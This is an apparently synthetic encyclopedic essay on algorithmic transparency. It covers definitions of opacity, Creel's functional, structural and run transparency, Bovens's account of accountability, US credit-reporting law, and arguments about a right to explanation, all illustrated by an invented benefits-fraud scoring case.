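# Algorithmic transparency as a research question: definitions, measurement and democratic accountability

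## What algorithmic transparency is and why it is studied

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which a given audience can get and understand information about an algorithmic system and its use. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, sorts or decides, together with the data, people and rules around it. Examples include the systems that produce credit scores and search rankings. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists study what algorithmic transparency consists of, how to measure it, and whether it helps the public hold the organisations that run these systems to account.

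Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. The benefits office runs her application through software that estimates the risk of fraud, and the software gives her a score of 78 out of 100. The office refuses anyone who scores above 70, so it writes to tell her that she does not qualify. She might first want to be told that the office used a score. If she learns that, she might ask what data the office had about her, what rule turned the data into a 78, who approved the software and the cut-off, and how often the software flags honest people.

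Her five questions match, almost one for one, a list that Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of journalism, drew up for news organisations in the mid-2010s. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on the public sector, reports his proposal that organisations disclose the presence of an algorithm, its data, its model, the human involvement in it, and its inferences, including their margins of error. The answers tend to be in different places. The claimant's data are in her file, but the software supplier may hold the rule, and an error rate exists only if somebody has checked past decisions. She could not work out the error rate from her own letter, however detailed it was. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) makes this point about rejected loan applicants, who each see only one outcome and so cannot tell whether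 the lender refuses one group more often than another.

### Disclosure, explanation and interpretability

In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. *Transparent to whom* notes that people also use the word for a large collection of procedures, as in "the Google algorithm". The wider term "algorithmic system" also includes things that no programmer wrote. For example, the cut-off of 70 may come from an office manual, but it decided the case as much as the code did.

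Disclosure is publishing or handing over information, whether or not anyone understands it. An explanation is an account, fit for a particular person, of why a system gave a particular output or works as it does. Interpretability is the degree to which people with technical access to a model can understand its inner workings. Each is related to transparency but distinct from it. If the office posts its source code on the web, it has disclosed the code, but the claimant probably understands no more than before. If an official tells her that three changes of address in a year pushed her over the cut-off, she has an explanation but still hasn't seen any of the code. If the software is a one-page table of points that any analyst in the office could follow, it is highly interpretable, but it remains opaque to her until she can see the table. An office whose model nobody can follow can still publish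 what the model is for, what data go into it and how often it is wrong.

Transparency has no single generally accepted definition, as Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena acknowledge in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024). Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska defined it as disclosure that enables "monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention" by interested parties. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen requires that outsiders have access to the code and data, and that someone can explain the outcomes in a way people understand. He considers access sufficient if independent experts can inspect the system, even if the public cannot download it. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman defined "meaningful transparency" as knowledge sufficient to approve or disapprove of an algorithm's performance, which they think an agency can provide without releasing source code.

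These definitions differ on whether publication alone is enough. If it is, a researcher can measure transparency by counting documents. If understanding matters too, the researcher has to ask who read the documents and how they understood them, and the same system may be transparent to an auditor but opaque to a claimant. The narrowest definition requires only public source code, but *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) points out that a process cannot be usefully transparent if its data are hidden, and that much of the data is too sensitive to publish. Public policy draws on the whole range of definitions. The case studies in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) range from rules that require a specific explanation technique to much broader duties of openness.

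### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the lack of transparency, whatever its cause. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* is the usual starting point for studying its causes. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning. The distinction is useful in practice because a remedy for one cause does little for the others.

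Organisations keep systems secret to protect trade or state secrets, to protect the privacy of people in the data, or to stop applicants from gaming the rules. The remedy for this secrecy is disclosure, whether voluntary or legally required, with confidential inspection as a fallback where full publication would do harm. Selbst and Barocas add that an organisation may hide only how a system works, or may also hide that it exists, which prevents people from asking about scores they do not know they have.

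People disagree about how much of this secrecy is warranted. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe an ongoing conflict between lawmakers who demand openness and online platforms that resist it, often by warning that users will game the system. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* argues that people can game a system only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Whether they can depends largely on how closely the scored facts track what the decision-maker cares about, and on how easily people can change those facts. Some apparent gaming is also harmless. For example, an applicant who starts paying her bills on time to raise her credit score has probably become a better credit risk.

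Lack of skill is a different obstacle, and more publication will not remove it. Most people cannot read code, and Selbst and Barocas observe that even some training in programming may not be enough. Education helps, as does an intermediary who can read the code for others, such as a journalist or a regulator's technical staff. *Transparent to whom* argues that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience, meaning people with the skill, interest and standing to examine what organisations disclose and act on it.

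The third cause defeats even experts with full access. In machine learning, programmers do not write the rules by hand; a program derives them from a large set of examples, and the resulting model may combine so many factors that nobody can follow it. Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that matter here. A model is easier to grasp if it is linear (equal steps in an input give equal steps in the output), monotonic (the output only ever moves in one direction as the input rises), continuous (it has no sudden jumps) and low in dimension (it has few variables). They illustrate the trouble with a real credit-scoring system of around 1980, which Winnie Taylor described at the time. It awarded points for time at the current address:

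| Time at current address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | back to 39 |

That is one input in a system simple enough to print on paper, and even that can't be explained in one line. Explaining a system with hundreds of interacting inputs is impossible without technical help. Engineers can build a simpler model from the start, approximate a complex one with a simple one, identify the factors that weighed most in a single decision, or let people vary the inputs and watch the output change. It is also possible to test the system's behaviour from the outside, without examining its inner workings.

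A law that requires disclosure of the code will not make a model understandable if its own makers cannot follow it, and an explanation tool is no use to a claimant who does not know she has been scored. Selbst and Barocas add a separate difficulty, nonintuitiveness, to Burrell's three causes. Suppose an office finds that people who apply on Mondays commit more fraud, and scores them accordingly. The rule is public and easy to apply, but nobody can explain why the pattern holds, and a better description of the model would not explain it either. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built the model, which alternatives they rejected and under what constraints, so that others can judge whether they took proper care.

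### Accountability

Writers on algorithms often conflate transparency and accountability. Valderrama and colleagues found some who treat accountability as one facet of transparency and others who treat transparency as one of several means to accountability. The definition that has done most to clarify the distinction comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, not algorithms. On his definition, an actor is accountable when it owes a particular forum an explanation and justification of what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

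The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor is a person or an organisation. In the benefits case it is the office, and perhaps the firm that sold the software, but never the software itself. All the elements of accountability are present if the claimant appeals to a tribunal that can make the office justify the score, question its officials and overturn the refusal. If the office only describes the software on its website, most of these elements are missing, because it has addressed nobody in particular and nobody can make it answer a follow-up question. Bovens concludes that openness is an important prerequisite of accountability but is not accountability itself, because transparency "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum".

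Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers ombudsmen, who in many countries get results without the power to punish, and the damage that bad publicity does to a career. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

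This notion is deliberately narrow. It covers only past conduct, so consulting residents before a city buys the software counts as participation rather than accountability. It also leaves out the everyday sense in which an "accountable" official is simply a good one. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls that sense accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism. The mechanism is more useful for empirical work because a researcher can look for a forum, questions and consequences. No definition settles whether disclosure actually leads a forum to act.

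### A short history

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave consumers access to their credit reports. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government said there must be "no personal-data record-keeping systems whose very existence is secret". Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, against discrimination in lending, in 1974.

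The duty to give reasons followed in 1976. The White House file *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) records that the amendments required lenders to answer an application within 30 days and to state specific reasons for a refusal, at least on request. They also let lenders consider an applicant's age if they used a statistically sound scoring system that did not count old age against anyone. In the same file, the federal Office of Consumer Affairs predicted that lenders who had to explain refusals would have an incentive to use only relevant criteria, and researchers are still testing versions of that prediction.

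The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which put the duty into practice, bars lenders from telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented claimant would therefore have learned more from an American bank than she did from her city. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still requires creditors to notify applicants of the action they take. The rule's limits were apparent early on. Taylor imagined an applicant who fell one point short on a score built from eight features, so that each feature was equally the reason. The Federal Reserve Board thought that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to help anyone.

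A second root of algorithmic transparency is freedom-of-information law, which gives the public a right to documents that the state holds. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena derive algorithmic transparency from this right, and cite a 2022 UNESCO count of 114 countries and territories that guarantee it in some form. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2014 report for Columbia Journalism School, Diakopoulos recounts how news organisations used a records request to obtain New York City's rankings of its teachers, which a statistical model had produced. Analysis of the data found a correlation of only 24 percent between a teacher's scores across different pupils or classes, so the scores were very noisy. The criteria behind the rankings remained unavailable, so outsiders could not tell why the scores were unstable.

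That report helped to start a line of journalism that investigates algorithms the way other journalists investigate officials. Its best-known product is the "Machine Bias" series, which the news organisation ProPublica began in May 2016. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos singles out the series' analysis of racial bias in the scores American courts use to predict reoffending.

The phrase "algorithmic transparency" was in use before 2016, when Diakopoulos and Koliska are commonly said to have coined it. EPIC (2014), the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, had urged "algorithmic transparency" on member countries at an OECD forum in Tokyo, and defined it as the principle that data processes that affect individuals should be public. A notice from CSISAC (2014), a civil-society body on whose steering committee Rotenberg sat, is dated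 3 October 2014. By the end of 2015, according to EPIC (2015), he was telling a UNESCO audience that knowledge of the algorithm was a human right. Valderrama and colleagues trace the term to a 2012 paper on Klout, a score of people's influence online. Diakopoulos and Koliska contributed a definition that later authors adopted and a list of things to disclose, which they developed through nine focus groups.

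Interest in algorithmic transparency grew quickly from the mid-2010s. A 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found that transparency was the most common principle. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency gave researchers a regular venue. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024), which describes a course for people who want more openness in their workplaces, draws on the conference's 2022 proceedings.

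### Kinds of evidence

Agreement on the principle of transparency did not settle what it achieves. Several kinds of research address that question, and none can replace the others. Conceptual argument can establish what would count as an answer to the claimant's questions, but not whether any office gives one. Legal analysis identifies what the office owes her under the law. To find out how much organisations disclose in practice, researchers build transparency indices, which score disclosures against a fixed list of indicators, or study algorithm registers, the public lists in which authorities describe the systems they use. Both methods measure what an organisation has published, but not whether it is true or whether anybody reads it.

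Outside testing can check whether what an organization discloses about its system is true. An auditor may feed the system controlled inputs and record the outputs, or a researcher may file records requests and see what an agency can produce. Experiments measure how explanations affect people. Researchers show some participants a decision with an explanation and others the same decision without one, then compare their trust or understanding. Random assignment makes this a fair test of whether the explanation caused any difference. But Valderrama and colleagues describe the experiments in their review as scenario-based, and people who imagine losing a benefit may not react as they would if they actually lost it.

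Case histories follow a real system after disclosure and can show all the steps from a published document to a corrected decision. They are prone to selection bias because researchers are more likely to study scandals, which leave long paper trails, than disclosures that nobody acted on, which leave little to write about. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore tend to make transparency look more effective than it is.

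## Philosophical analysis of what can be known about a system, and by whom

Philosophers who study transparency mostly propose definitions or distinctions and look for counterexamples, rather than collect data. If a definition counts a system as transparent but almost anyone would call it opaque, the definition needs to be revised. A counterexample can be invented, because one coherent case is enough to show that one thing can exist without the other, however rarely that happens.

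### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual starting point is Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science. He defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. For a simulation, these are roughly the computations that justify the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if she could never know them all, given the kind of being she is. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to everyone, because they involve more computation than any group of people could examine. He uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem that humans have to judge methods that exceed human abilities.

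The reference to a time is also useful outside science. A benefits office's fraud software, for example, may be much less opaque to a caseworker after she has read the manual. Teaching can remove this kind of opacity, but not essential opacity.

In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Claus Beisbart doubts that Humphreys's definition of opacity is clear enough to apply, because it does not specify which elements are relevant. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know the result of each, because she looks at those results. If we divide it into billions of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the definition may fail to classify the simulation as opaque.

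Beisbart also tests the definition on an invented person, "super-scientist Susan", who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She may still not see how one step led to the next, or be able to say what would have happened if a step had gone differently, so she knows everything relevant without understanding the simulation. Beisbart therefore treats opacity as a disposition to resist both knowledge and understanding, and a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to grasp why its results arise. On this account, a caseworker who has never opened the manual on her shelf doesn't know the rules, but her ignorance does not by itself make the system opaque, because she could have learned them without difficulty.

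Beisbart has scientists of average ability in mind, but most benefits claimants are not scientists. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Hajo Greif asks whether transparency belongs to the AI system or to the situation of the person trying to know something about it, and leans towards the second. People differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and there is often no common standard for which facts matter. Even essential opacity depends on the limits of human minds, so a system that is essentially opaque to humans might not be opaque to a knower with greater capacities.

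Transparency seems best described as a relation between a system and the person trying to understand it. Whether a program is too long to follow, for example, depends not only on its length but also on who is reading it and how much time she has. A transparency score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an audience as well as a system.

Greif also draws on Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model works and not knowing what it represents. A caseworker might follow every step in the arithmetic of a fraud score and still not know whether the score tracks fraud or only a chaotic home life. Greif thinks this second kind of ignorance is especially hard to overcome in computer models. A computer uses the same few basic operations whatever it is modelling, so a single operation has no more meaning than a single letter of the alphabet. To learn what the output means, people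 have to compare it with something outside the program, such as the results of past fraud investigations.

### Functional, structural and run transparency

Even an expert with full access to a system can know some things about it and not others. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, two of the causes of opacity that Burrell identified, and distinguishes three forms of transparency: functional (which algorithm the program carries out), structural (how the code carries it out) and run (what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data).

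An invented example shows the difference. A benefits office counts each claimant's late reports and changes of address over the past twelve months. Each late report adds 2 points and each change of address adds 1, and the program flags anyone with 5 points or more for investigation. If *L* is the number of late reports and *A* the number of changes of address, then:

score = 2*L* + *A*, with a flag if the score is 5 or more

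Anyone who knows that the program follows this rule has functional transparency. She can work out that three late reports trigger a flag and that two do not. She can also see that five moves in a year trigger one, even for someone who has never reported late, and she may think that unfair to people in insecure housing.

Creel insists that structural transparency means understanding how the code produces the result, which takes more than knowing the rule or being able to read the code. Programmers could write this rule in many ways. One program might go through a list of events and add points for each, while another fetches two totals from a database and combines them. A person who knows only the rule cannot tell which program the office has. If she understands the code, she can say which file supplies each total and what else would change if somebody altered the way the program counts moves.

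Now suppose that the address file normally arrives every night from the city's housing register. One night in March the transfer fails, and the program uses its last copy, from the previous June. A woman with two late reports has not moved for nineteen months, so she should score 4. But her last move was only ten months old in June, so the June file still counts it. A man with two late reports moved in January, and the June file does not include his move.

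| Claimant | Late reports | True moves in past year | Moves in June file | Correct score | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 (flag) |
| Man | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 (flag) | 4 |

An inspector who checks the published rule will find that it matches the office's policy. If she then reads the code, she will find that it adds up the points correctly. She may notice that the program accepts an old file without a warning, but she cannot learn from the code that this happened in March. The woman knows her own history, so she can work out that she should have scored 4 and suspect a mistake, though she cannot tell where it occurred. Only the record of that night's run, with the date of the address file, reveals the error. The man has no reason to complain, so his case may never be discovered.

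Real systems fail in similar ways. Creel describes balloon-borne telescopes in which cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, leaving no sign in the algorithm or the code. She also discusses scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which often use the number of past arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the score reflects that bias. An expert could study the rule and the code for years without finding it, because that requires knowing how the data was produced. Run transparency in this sense covers much more than what happens on the night of the run. In the benefits office, it might include finding that many "late" reports had sat in the office's own post room for a week.

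Creel argues that none of the three forms entails another. Many different programs can carry out the same algorithm, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing the code. Conversely, an expert who has all the numerical weights of a small neural network can trace how every unit responds to a picture, but may still be unable to state the rule the network uses to tell one kind of picture from another. A technician might know exactly which machine and files a run used without knowing what the program was for.

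These forms of transparency are logically independent, but in practice evidence for one often helps with another, as Creel accepts. A published rule gives functional transparency only if the program follows it, and to confirm that, someone has to read the code or test the program. Comparing programs can also help. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, and differences in the results led them to coding errors previously unknown in their field.

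### Whether to give up where opacity remains

Creel developed her distinction partly in reply to philosophers who thought science would have to do without transparency in some areas. In a 2004 book, Humphreys had argued that where scientists cannot remove opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency, improve their models by trial and error, and treat the steps between model and result as a black box.

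In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg concluded that "analytic understanding" of complex climate models is extremely difficult or even impossible. A scientist has analytic understanding if she can say how far each part of a model contributes to its successes and failures. Large climate models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and so on, which interact as the program runs, so nobody can judge one of them by itself. Modellers also add kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, and later parts of the model come to depend on them.

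Creel first argues that people want transparency and are right to want it. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, detectors record about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. Physicists want to be able to check how the software chooses. Often a computed result cannot be verified independently, so examining the process is the best chance of catching an error. Many scientific explanations also depend on knowing how the parts of something produce its behaviour, which inputs and outputs alone cannot show.

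Creel's more important argument is that her opponents each looked for one kind of transparency and gave up on the whole idea when they could not get it. Humphreys wanted to divide a computation into steps that a person could examine. The real obstacle is the size of large programs, since examining every step could take longer than a lifetime. Humphreys blamed the speed of computers, but even the simplest sum runs too fast to watch, and anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. A person who did examine every step of a large program might still not understand how the steps worked together, which is also Susan's problem.

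Lenhard and Winsberg wanted to attribute a model's successes and failures to its parts. Creel replies that a researcher can do this and still understand little. Her example is a well-known model by the economist Ray Fair, in which a strong economy tends to get the governing party re-elected. Political scientists can say that the economy accounts for the model's success, but they wanted to know why voters behave this way, which the correlation did not explain.

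Creel thinks that partial transparency is often enough for a particular purpose. One of her examples is LIME, a tool that explains single decisions of a complex model. It makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a medical system, it might report that sneezing and headache without fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency because doctors learn which features mattered in that case. Her classification is generous, since functional transparency was supposed to be knowledge of the whole algorithm, and she herself points out that the original system never builds LIME's simple model. A doctor could use the list of features to spot an absurd correlation, such as toe injuries in a prediction of short sight, but would be wrong to treat it as the system's actual procedure.

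Evidence from climate science also suggests that the pessimists went too far. Ryan O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) collects cases in which modellers traced an error to a component. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that this does not show exactly how much of the error came from the clouds and how much from their interaction with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin responds that they could say the same about any diagnosis, and then no evidence would bear on their claim. His response seems right, at least against the view that diagnosis is impossible, but his cases do not show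 that it is easy or that scientists usually succeed.

### Ten limits of the transparency ideal

The philosophers of science mostly wrote about experts who want to understand their own tools. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the broader idea that people who can see into a system can understand it and hold it to account. They list ten limits of this ideal.

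Some of the limits of transparency concern its consequences. It achieves little if the people it exposes do not mind and nobody has the power to make them change. It can do harm, for example by exposing vulnerable people to hostile authorities. It does not necessarily build trust, and Ananny and Crawford found little good empirical work showing that it does.

Other criticisms of the transparency ideal concern its assumptions about public life. It places a heavy burden on individuals, who must find and interpret information as if they were shoppers in a perfect market. Professionals have an interest in guarding their expertise, so they may only appear to be open with outsiders. Calls for transparency can also suggest that the only options are complete secrecy and complete openness. Ananny and Crawford contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of Afghan war logs with some redactions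 that its press partners demanded, with Edward Snowden, who let trusted journalists decide what the public needed to see.

The remaining four concern knowledge. A large volume of information can hide what matters, people can see a system without understanding it, some systems are too complex for even their builders to understand, and systems change over time. Humphreys raised the problem of complexity. The other three are easier to judge with the benefits office in mind.

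The woman with the wrong score would learn little from 40,000 lines of source code, so Ananny and Crawford are right that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it. But most claimants could understand the scoring rule, which takes two sentences to state. Ananny and Crawford also cite education research suggesting that people learn about complex systems by experimenting with them. A web page where she could change the number of late reports and see how the score changed would give her some of the ability Susan lacked to say what would have happened if things had been different.

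Too much information is harder to deal with, because it can hide what readers need. Ananny and Crawford cite work by Cynthia Stohl and colleagues, who distinguish accidental concealment of this kind from deliberate concealment, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. If the benefits office released three years of nightly logs, they would include the date of the June file, but probably nobody would find it. A short summary with the age of every input file would solve the problem, but somebody has to know in advance that file dates matter. If the office alone decides what goes into the summary, it can also leave out whatever embarrasses it. A summary is therefore a safe remedy only if readers, or people acting for them, can influence what it contains and check it against the full record.

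Change over time is partly a problem of record-keeping. Code and data that the office publishes in January describe the system as it was in January. A claimant usually wants to know about one decision on one date, and she could learn about it years later from a dated copy of the program and a log of the run. This works less well for systems that keep learning from new data, or for platforms whose behaviour depends on millions of users, and it fails if nobody kept a log. Ananny and Crawford repeat a warning from Diakopoulos that a program might compute a stand-in for race and hold it only briefly in memory, leaving no record for anyone to request later. Run transparency therefore requires someone to decide to keep the evidence before anyone knows of an error.

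### Whether the limits apply only to disclosure

All three of these objections apply to an organisation that publishes material and does nothing more. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) argues that publishing alone is not transparency. On this account, transparency is always of something, for a particular audience and purpose, and it exists when that audience can get relevant, understandable information sufficient for the purpose. The paper treats transparency as a state of affairs and openness as an attitude of the organisation, so a leak can create transparency about an organisation that is not open.

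Hayes and colleagues define transparency to include understandable information, so a system that its audience cannot understand does not count as transparent. It is fair to object that this settles their argument by definition, but the definition is still useful because it turns a vague ideal into something a researcher can check. She could take the record of the March run as the object, a welfare adviser as the audience and an appeal against the flag as the purpose, and then test whether advisers who receive the record can identify the stale file.

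The definition does not help with the limits that concern consequences. Even if an adviser understands exactly how the June file turned a 4 into a 5, the flag remains if nobody can make the office reverse its decision. Full information could also harm the claimant, for example if the log revealed her address to a violent former partner.

Ananny and Crawford would also say that Creel's three forms all concern the inside of the program, and that people should examine the whole system, including the staff and institutions around the software. In the example, someone decided that the program should use an old file instead of stopping, and the caseworkers may have treated a flag as proof of fraud. An expert with all three forms of transparency might know none of this. Hayes and colleagues accept the point. They place Creel's forms among the technical levels at which people can examine a system,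 and add two more levels, the organisation and society.

Ananny and Crawford still wanted people to pursue accountability, and they described the limits of transparency as openings for better approaches. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* takes up that suggestion by proposing ways to make written and visual accounts of public-sector data systems relevant and useful to different groups of people. It draws on the difficulties its researchers had in producing such accounts.

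Philosophical argument cannot establish how common each form of opacity is. The stale address file shows that an error can occur even when the rule and the code are correct, but it does not show whether most wrong flags in real benefits offices come from bad rules, faulty code, old data or hurried staff. To find out, researchers would have to sample wrong decisions and trace each to its source. A definition also cannot predict whether anyone would check the age of the office's files if the office published it every morning. If claimants' advisers did, they might catch the next failed transfer within a day.

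## Political theory on why transparency is owed and when it produces accountability

The woman with the wrong score would probably feel that the benefits office owed her an explanation. Many political philosophers would agree, but for different reasons, which have practical consequences. If the office owes the explanation to her, it should fit her situation and help her do something about the decision. If the office owes it to the public, a parliamentary committee might be a better recipient, and it might not matter much whether she reads it.

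### A right to an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that the right to an explanation belongs to the people a decision affects. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

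On her view, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument is roughly this:

1. In powerful institutions that they cannot avoid, people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
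2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, whether software or a bureaucracy produces them.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide adequate explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs, all of which involved personality tests, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, so a piece of evidence seems to have been enough for the complaint.

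Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign. Until she knows why the employer uses the score, she can't say what is wrong with using it. This reply is good, but it also suggests that an explanation would be of limited use to an applicant who has nobody to help her.

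The fourth premise raises a dilemma, because a short explanation may leave out whatever the person needs, while one tailored to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain the general rules and the reasons for them, and give people free access to experts who can help them use the information. Welfare caseworkers used to do some of this. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received notices reading "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

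Knowing a system's general rules can help people correct its mistakes. An Australian government system known as Robodebt looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. He has no income while claiming, but the calculation assigns him 1,000 dollars of income every fortnight, so he appears to have claimed too much. Vredenburgh notes that once awareness campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. The woman in the benefits example could likewise use the published scoring rule to show that her score was wrong.

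Some philosophers doubt that a right to explanation is the appropriate remedy. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue against any general right to explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research, a group with which both are affiliated, they think such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

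Checking outcomes would reveal patterns that no individual explanation can, such as a high rate of false alarms in one district. But an office with an excellent overall record still makes some mistakes, and a person who suffers one needs a way to show it. Vredenburgh makes the duty to explain depend on the stakes. Where an institution imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements, she would rule out procedures too opaque for people to learn how to comply. Where an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, she would allow more abstract explanations, and where the stakes are low she would require none.

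### What the powerful owe to the community

A right that individuals must exercise themselves will not uncover the case of the man whose score was too low. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person they have decided about, so his argument covers this case.

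By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. His argument has three premises:

1. Except where the stakes are overwhelming, people may exercise power only if they follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (authority).
2. Power is legitimate and authorised only if members of the community can find out that it is. He calls this the publicity requirement.
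3. They cannot find out unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions, including what their software does.

He concludes that anyone who exercises power through software must be able to explain it to a reasonably competent citizen.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Lazar rejects the view that a secretive government which follows all the rules is legitimate without its citizens knowing it. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. She really is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give her authority and failed.

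The example shows that people need to be able to verify who holds an office, but it is less clear that they also need to know how the official chooses whom to fine. To argue that they do, Lazar appeals to equality and self-government. He says an official is not treating you as an equal if you cannot tell whether she is. He also imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks she governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same holds for a community that relies on a model nobody understands.

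This duty differs from Vredenburgh's in that the office does not have to explain every decision, as long as it could if asked, and may often explain the whole system instead of single cases. The duty also applies when the decision was correct. If the office caught a real fraudster through an unauthorised search of his bank records, he might have little to complain about, but everyone else would still have reason to object to the search.

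It also changes the argument about secrecy. The risk that claimants will game a fraud model is a reason to withhold its details from them, but a much weaker reason to withhold those details from a committee of elected representatives. In Lazar's comparison with military AI, nobody expects an army to explain its targeting to the enemy, but the army should answer in a secure setting to the people who oversee it on behalf of the public.

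A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that researchers can test a drug in randomised trials, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. Neither is reliably true when governments or companies make predictions about people. His reply allows opaque systems where independent tests are good and interests are aligned, which seems right.

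### Reasons that everyone could accept

People may reject the reasons they are given for a decision. Binns (2017) starts from this problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. In his example, a bank rejects a loan application and explains that its model has predicted defaults well in the past, but the applicant does not trust machine learning. If the bank's standards determine whether the explanation is adequate, giving it is a formality, but if the applicant's standards do, anyone with unusual views can veto even an accurate and fair system.

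Binns borrows the idea of public reason from political philosophers such as John Rawls. Reasonable people disagree about morality, religion and what counts as good evidence, and it is wrong to impose a decision on someone for reasons she could reasonably reject. A system's operator must therefore be able to justify its decisions by principles that all reasonable members of society could accept. Equality of opportunity might qualify, but a religious doctrine would not, even if it were true.

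The requirement applies to applicants as well as operators. If landlords have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from the data behind its scoring system, a tenant who used to benefit will find it harder to get a flat. He can't reasonably complain, because his religion was never an acceptable ground for preferring him.

Public reason is less helpful when people disagree about which principles they share. For example, women are on average more careful drivers, but being a woman does not itself cause careful driving, so people may disagree about whether the correlation is a good enough reason for an insurer to charge women less. Binns suggests asking whether the scientific claims involved are widely accepted, but people can accept the same statistics and still disagree about whether using them is fair. A society's shared assumptions may also be prejudiced.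 Binns's account gives a clearer answer when an operator can say only that a neural network produced the result. He thinks we may then decide that the operator's justification fails by default.

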